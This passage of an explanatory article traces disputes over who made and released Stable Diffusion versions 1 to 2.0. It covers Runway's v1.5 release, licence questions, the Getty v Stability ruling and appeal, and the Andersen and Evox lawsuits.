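In August, Stability had promised more versions without giving dates, and by October some users were complaining that they had been waiting for v1.5 for weeks. Daniel Jeffries, Stability's chief information officer, wrote in a blog post that month that regulators and the public wanted the company to do more to prevent illegal and harmful uses, and that Stability had therefore chosen to release v1.5 more slowly than the earlier checkpoints. He also criticised other groups for leaking the model to get publicity.

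In the Hugging Face thread, one user blamed the delay on Anna Eshoo, a California congresswoman who had raised concerns about the model with federal officials. Others argued that holding back v1.5 would achieve little, because v1.4 was already public and users had quickly learned to turn off its filter. That is a strong objection to the delay as a safety measure, since the two versions were trained in such similar ways. Stability may still have been sincere in its explanation, and it did filter adult images out of the training data for its next model.

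### Did the licence already permit the release?

A user in the thread argued that Runway was legally free to publish version 1.5, and that nobody could steal a model that had already been given to everyone. Version 1.5 began from the weights of v1.2, which CompVis had released under a licence that irrevocably allowed people to distribute "Derivatives of the Model".

The first part of the argument is well supported. The licence's definition of derivatives covers all modifications to the model and other models created from its weights to perform similarly. A checkpoint that continues from v1.2 easily fits this definition. Runway also appears to have met the main condition for distribution, since its *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page lists the same licence, with the same forbidden uses.

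The second part goes too far. CompVis could license its own rights in v1.2, but not rights that somebody else might have in later training. The licence lets people who modify the model add their own copyright notice and set different terms for their modifications, as long as they keep the restrictions on use, and it doesn't require them to publish the result. A company could therefore build a private model on v1.2, and the CompVis licence would not give an employee who took a copy permission to publish it. The user applied the same reasoning to models that had leaked from another company, where it is just as weak.

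The merits of Stability's complaint depended on who had made v1.5 and what they had agreed. If Esser or Runway made it and had promised Stability nothing, the licence gave Runway the permission it needed to build on v1.2. Esser was also a named copyright owner of version 1, so he was in a stronger position than an ordinary user. If Stability's staff made v1.5, or if Runway had agreed to wait for Stability's approval, Stability might have had a good complaint despite the licence. Neither company produced such an agreement in the thread. Paying for the processors would not by itself have given Stability the copyright. Its decision to withdraw suggests that it had little else to rely on, although it may only have wanted to end an embarrassing argument.

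Other users thought Runway was taking advantage of Stability's reputation and should have given the model a different name. The licence gave Runway no right to use the licensors' trademarks or imply their endorsement, but it named Rombach and Esser as the licensors, so this clause would not obviously have helped Stability. Passos had seen a similar problem in August, involving a careless user rather than a rival company. In a later document, Stability AI listed v1.5 as a Runway release.

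BigDATAwire's *Stable Diffusion Collaborator Raises $50M, Touts Democratization of AI-Created Content* (2022) reported in December that the two companies also shared an investor, Coatue. Stability had announced $101 million in funding in October, and Runway now had $50 million in new funding, so both had commercial reasons to want credit for the model.

### Rombach's move and version 2.0

Rombach joined Stability that autumn as Head of Research and kept working from Germany. The court did not give an exact date, but he was there by 24 November, when Stability released version 2.0. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* credits CompVis with leading version 1 and names Rombach and Katherine Crowson as the leaders of the company's new work.

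Version 2.0 was still a latent diffusion model, but its developers trained it from scratch. They replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed with Stability's support. Stability's DeepFloyd team selected the training images from LAION-5B, and the developers then used LAION's detector to remove adult content. The new models could make pictures of 768 × 768 pixels as well as 512 × 512. Stability also released a model that makes images four times as wide and as tall, and one that estimates the depth of a scene and uses it to keep the layout in a new picture.

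This time Stability published the code on its own GitHub page and the weights on its own Hugging Face page, under a revised licence called CreativeML Open RAIL++-M. The licence named Stability as a copyright owner, which the version 1 licence had not done. Stability added the model to its API the next day and to DreamStudio around 1 December.

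## Disputes over credit and responsibility, 2023 to 2026

### Ommer's complaint and Mostaque's reply

In early June 2023 Forbes published a critical investigation of Emad Mostaque, based on interviews with more than 30 people. In it, Björn Ommer said that, as far as he knew, Stability had at first been unaware of his group's work. "They jumped on this wagon only later on," he said, according to PetaPixel, and added that a company with a huge press department "can rebrand history". Mostaque published a reply saying that Stability had made "repeated public statements" that it was a collaborator in developing the first release, alongside Ommer's group and Runway.

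The name "Stable Diffusion" can mean either the method or the trained weights, and Ommer and Mostaque seem to have used it differently. If it means the method, Ommer is right, since nobody from Stability co-wrote the 2021 paper. If it means the weights people downloaded in August 2022, his "later on" is wrong, because those weights were trained on Stability's cluster. Mostaque's reply concerned the first release, so it fits the weights. "Collaborator" is a fair word for a company that paid for the computing, but it is vague and could equally describe a company that had done half the research.

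Ommer's complaint about publicity is harder to settle. PetaPixel reports that Mostaque put out press releases that did not mention the program's origins. That is true of Stability's announcement of 22 August 2022, but the one twelve days earlier named Esser and Robin Rombach as the leaders, and the one for version 2.0 credited them again. So Mostaque was right that Stability had repeatedly acknowledged the program's origins, but few DreamStudio users probably read those announcements.

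Stability was vaguer when it addressed politicians. In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, a statement to the US House of Representatives in May 2023, the company wrote that in 2022 it had "collaborated with research partners to release an open model known as Stable Diffusion", but it didn't name the partners. It also wrote that people used the model under "our ethical use license", and linked to a licence on its own GitHub page. That was reasonable for version 2.0, which Stability released in 2022, but the licence for version 1 named Rombach and Esser as copyright owners. A member of Congress could easily have concluded that Stability had published the first model too, although Stability argued in the Getty case that it had not.

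Runway had its own claim to credit. In February 2023 an MIT Technology Review headline called it "the original startup behind Stable Diffusion". That is generous, since Runway employed one of the paper's five authors, although he was also one of the two lead developers of version 1. The same month, Stability employees complained in a private chat about what they saw as misinformation in an article from the magazine, presumably this one. The High Court of Justice found this chat inconclusive about Stability's part in the development.

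### Why the release of version 1 mattered in the Getty case

Getty Images sued Stability in London in January 2023, and the trial took place in June 2025. By closing submissions Getty had dropped much of its case. It gave up its claim over the training because it had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the United Kingdom, and its claim over copies of its pictures in the model's output because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

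Two main claims were left. One concerned trade marks, because the model sometimes produced pictures with something like a Getty or iStock watermark. The other was for secondary copyright infringement, which under English law includes importing or distributing an "article" that a company knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Getty argued that the model's weights counted as an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright. It did not argue that the weights contained copies of its photographs.

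Getty argued that the model was imported when someone in the UK downloaded it. DreamStudio and Stability's API ran the model on computers abroad and sent back only the images, so for version 1 Getty could rely only on downloads from the CompVis pages. It therefore had to show that Stability was responsible for the release on those pages, and it accepted that its secondary copyright claim over v1.1 to v1.4 would otherwise fail.

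### The ruling of 4 November 2025

Getty relied mainly on an admission in Stability's written defence that it had "launched" Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It also cited Mostaque's messages from that summer about "our" model and his launch plans, and Stability's announcements, which linked to the CompVis pages. Getty saw this as evidence that Stability controlled the model as its own product.

The judge, Joanna Smith, disagreed. She thought collaborators would naturally use the words "we" and "our". She also cited a post by Mostaque from 4 June 2023 that called Stability "a collaborator in the development of the first release of Stable Diffusion". The date and wording match his reply to Forbes, which he wrote to defend Stability's share of the credit. In court, the post supported Stability's case that it was not responsible for the release.

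She held that the links only directed readers to the model. The README and the licence pointed to CompVis, and she saw nothing odd in a research group wanting to publish "the fruits of its labours" on its own pages. She called Stability the commercial arm of the collaboration and CompVis the research and development arm. She concluded that Stability was not directly liable for the release of version 1 on the CompVis pages.

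The training needed less analysis. Smith held that a company is not directly liable for infringement merely for facilitating, directing, commissioning or even procuring someone else's act. Getty could have tried to argue that Stability was jointly liable with CompVis or Runway, but it had expressly ruled this out in a court order of March 2025. Smith therefore did not need to decide how much of the development work Stability had done, and found only that it was involved.

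### What the court did not hear

Nobody who took part in the release testified about it, and Rombach, Esser and Mostaque did not appear. The only witness evidence Smith identified about the release came from a Getty executive, Andrea Gagliano, who confirmed that version 1 was on the CompVis pages. Getty suggested that the court should hold Mostaque's absence against Stability, but Smith refused, partly because nobody had tried to find out whether Mostaque was available.

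Richard Vencu's absence as a witness was more awkward. He had worked for LAION and then on Stability's training infrastructure, and had taken part in several of the 2022 chats. Stability had planned to call him but changed its mind the day before he was due to testify. Its solicitors later said that his evidence concerned computing resources, which mattered less after Getty dropped its claim over training in the UK. They also mentioned the risk that Getty would question him about child abuse images in LAION's data, and said he might have needed his own legal advice on that subject.

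Smith accepted that Vencu no doubt had relevant evidence about the training, and possibly about the release. She might have drawn an inference against Stability if Getty had first made out a basic case, but she thought the documents contradicted Getty's case.

The missing witnesses probably made little difference to the finding on the release. The pages and the licence were public, and the parties had agreed to disclose documents on this question, yet Getty found no stronger evidence than Mostaque's messages. The witnesses' absence matters more for the history of the training, because the employees' chat suggests that Stability may have played a bigger role, and nobody explained it in court.

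Stability accepted that offering version 1 through DreamStudio and its API could make it liable for trade mark infringement, even though other people had led the decisions about the model's training. The technical experts on both sides agreed that the watermarks appeared because the model had trained on watermarked pictures. CompVis did not start filtering those pictures out until v1.2, and the filter was imperfect. Stability conceded that watermarks from version 1 were a "non-trivial" problem, but said it meant worldwide and not necessarily in the UK.

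### The appeal

Smith also dismissed the secondary copyright claim over the later models, ruling that the weights were not an "infringing copy". But she found some trade mark infringement, which the lawyers Popple and Acton (2026) describe as "limited and historic". In December 2025 she allowed Getty to appeal on the copyright claim and refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. In that ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), she described Getty's appeal as "a pure question of law" that no court had considered before.

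Getty took its argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. No decision seems to have come out by early December.

The appeal is unlikely to change the finding about version 1. If Getty wins, the ruling would most obviously affect models such as 2.0 and XL, which Stability accepts it released for download itself. To win on version 1 as well, Getty would have to overturn a finding of fact about who put the files on the CompVis pages. Smith did not list the grounds of appeal, so Getty could still try, but a question about the meaning of "infringing copy" does not involve that finding.

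### What the artists allege against Runway

Getty did not sue Runway, and it dropped Runway's v1.5 release from its claim. But Runway is a defendant in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a proposed class action that artists filed in California in January 2023.

The artists first sued Stability, Midjourney and DeviantArt. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint that October, leaving only a claim against Stability over the use of the artists' pictures in training. The artists then filed an amended complaint that added seven plaintiffs and made Runway a defendant. They allege that Runway helped to train Stable Diffusion, distributed it with Stability and built it into a product called AI Magic Tools. Their direct infringement claim against Runway focuses on the training of v1.5. The claims against Stability concern versions 2.0 and XL 1.0, and DeviantArt faces a claim for copying a CompVis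 model into its own image generator. CompVis and LMU are not defendants, although they developed and published the version that DeviantArt allegedly used.

Runway asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, but not the direct infringement claim about training. In *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Runway’s Motion to Dismiss*, the artists overstated this when they wrote that Runway "concedes" the claim, because a defendant can leave a claim unchallenged at this stage and still deny the facts later. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024) records only that Runway did not challenge the claim.

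Runway challenged the artists' argument that the model itself contains their works in some form. Getty had not made this argument about its photographs in its London case. The artists relied partly on Mostaque's statement that Stability and its collaborators had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. His statement conflicts with what Stability told the House, which was that the model does not store the original works.

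It can't be literally true of every picture, because two gigabytes divided among the roughly 600 million pictures in LAION's aesthetic collection is about three bytes each. But a model can memorise some of its training images. The experts in the Getty case cited research that found this happening with images that appeared between 200 and 3,000 times in the data. Orrick left the question for later and allowed the claim to proceed.

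Runway also objected that the artists were relying on comments by Stability's executives, not Runway's, to show that Runway had encouraged infringement. Orrick let the encouragement claim proceed as well. He thought it was enough, at that stage, to allege that Runway had helped train the model, knew how it worked and distributed it. He dismissed the claims that Runway had removed copyright information from the pictures.

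A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the allegations are true, so none of this establishes what Runway did. The first real test of the evidence will be the hearing on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Orrick had planned it for February 2027, but in September 2026 he moved it to 29 September 2027, as PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports. There is no trial date. Of the pending cases, this one seems the most likely to produce evidence about who trained v1.5, because the claim against Runway depends on that question.

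### The Evox suit

Evox, which photographs cars and licenses the pictures, filed another case in California on 2 July 2026. It is suing Runway, Hugging Face, DeviantArt and three Stability companies over about 104,000 photographs that it says were in LAION's datasets.

EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) alleges that Stability gave LAION money and computing power to create LAION-5B because Stability wanted pictures to train Stable Diffusion. LAION named Stability as a sponsor, and Stability admitted in London that it had donated hosting, which partly supports the claim, but the motive is only an allegation. The complaint also dates the release of LAION-5B to October 2022, which cannot be right because LAION announced the dataset in March and CompVis used it for a model published in August.

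Evox alleges that all the defendants worked together as a joint venture or common enterprise, and that each controlled it and contributed resources to it. This is close to the argument about shared responsibility that Getty chose not to make. The organisations described version 1 as a collaboration, which supports Evox's claim, but by October 2022 Stability was trying to get Runway's v1.5 taken down, which weakens it.

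The complaint also casts some doubt on Stability's assurance to the House that its training datasets respected robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated programs should avoid. Evox says its sites had used such files for years and that it required its customers to take similar measures. If that is true and the photographs were still in the data, either a robots.txt file failed to keep them out or they came from sites without one.

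On 12 October 2026, Stability, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss Evox's suit. Stability argues that the training was fair use and that Evox sued too late, because the model and the datasets had been public for more than three years. Runway and DeviantArt add that they did not train the model, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). The hearing is set for 11 January 2027.

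Runway's denial is plausible for v1.1 to v1.4 if it means the company did not run or pay for the training. It is still striking, because Runway says Esser led research on the core model. The denial is harder to assess for v1.5, because Runway's chief executive had presented that checkpoint as a continuation of the company's own work.

### Version 1.5 and the abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse images. The finding raised concerns about v1.5, because its developers had trained it on a subset of that dataset and it was still very popular. The finding does not prove that the subset included any of the images. But v1.5 descends from v1.1, which CompVis had trained on a much broader selection of LAION's English-language pictures, so the risk goes back to the first training run.

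Stability said that it had neither released nor maintained v1.5. It was right about the release, since Runway had published the checkpoint against Stability's wishes. But Stability had called that release a leak of its intellectual property in October 2022, and it had paid to train the weights on which v1.5 was built. Stability mentioned neither fact in its statement. In fairness, it had given safety as its reason for holding v1.5 back.

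Runway offered no comparable account of its responsibility. At the end of August 2024 it removed v1.5 from its Hugging Face page, which it described as the planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. That may be true, but it does not explain the timing, eight months after the Stanford report. The removal had a limited effect because other people had already copied the weights, and the licence allowed them to keep sharing those copies.

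### Where the five authors went

Ommer stayed at LMU Munich. His four co-authors on the latent diffusion paper all went to work for Stability, including Esser, who left Runway to do so. In March 2024 the Stable Diffusion 3 paper listed Rombach, Esser, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz as Stability researchers. By August all four had left for Black Forest Labs, a new German company that makes image generators, with Rombach as chief executive.
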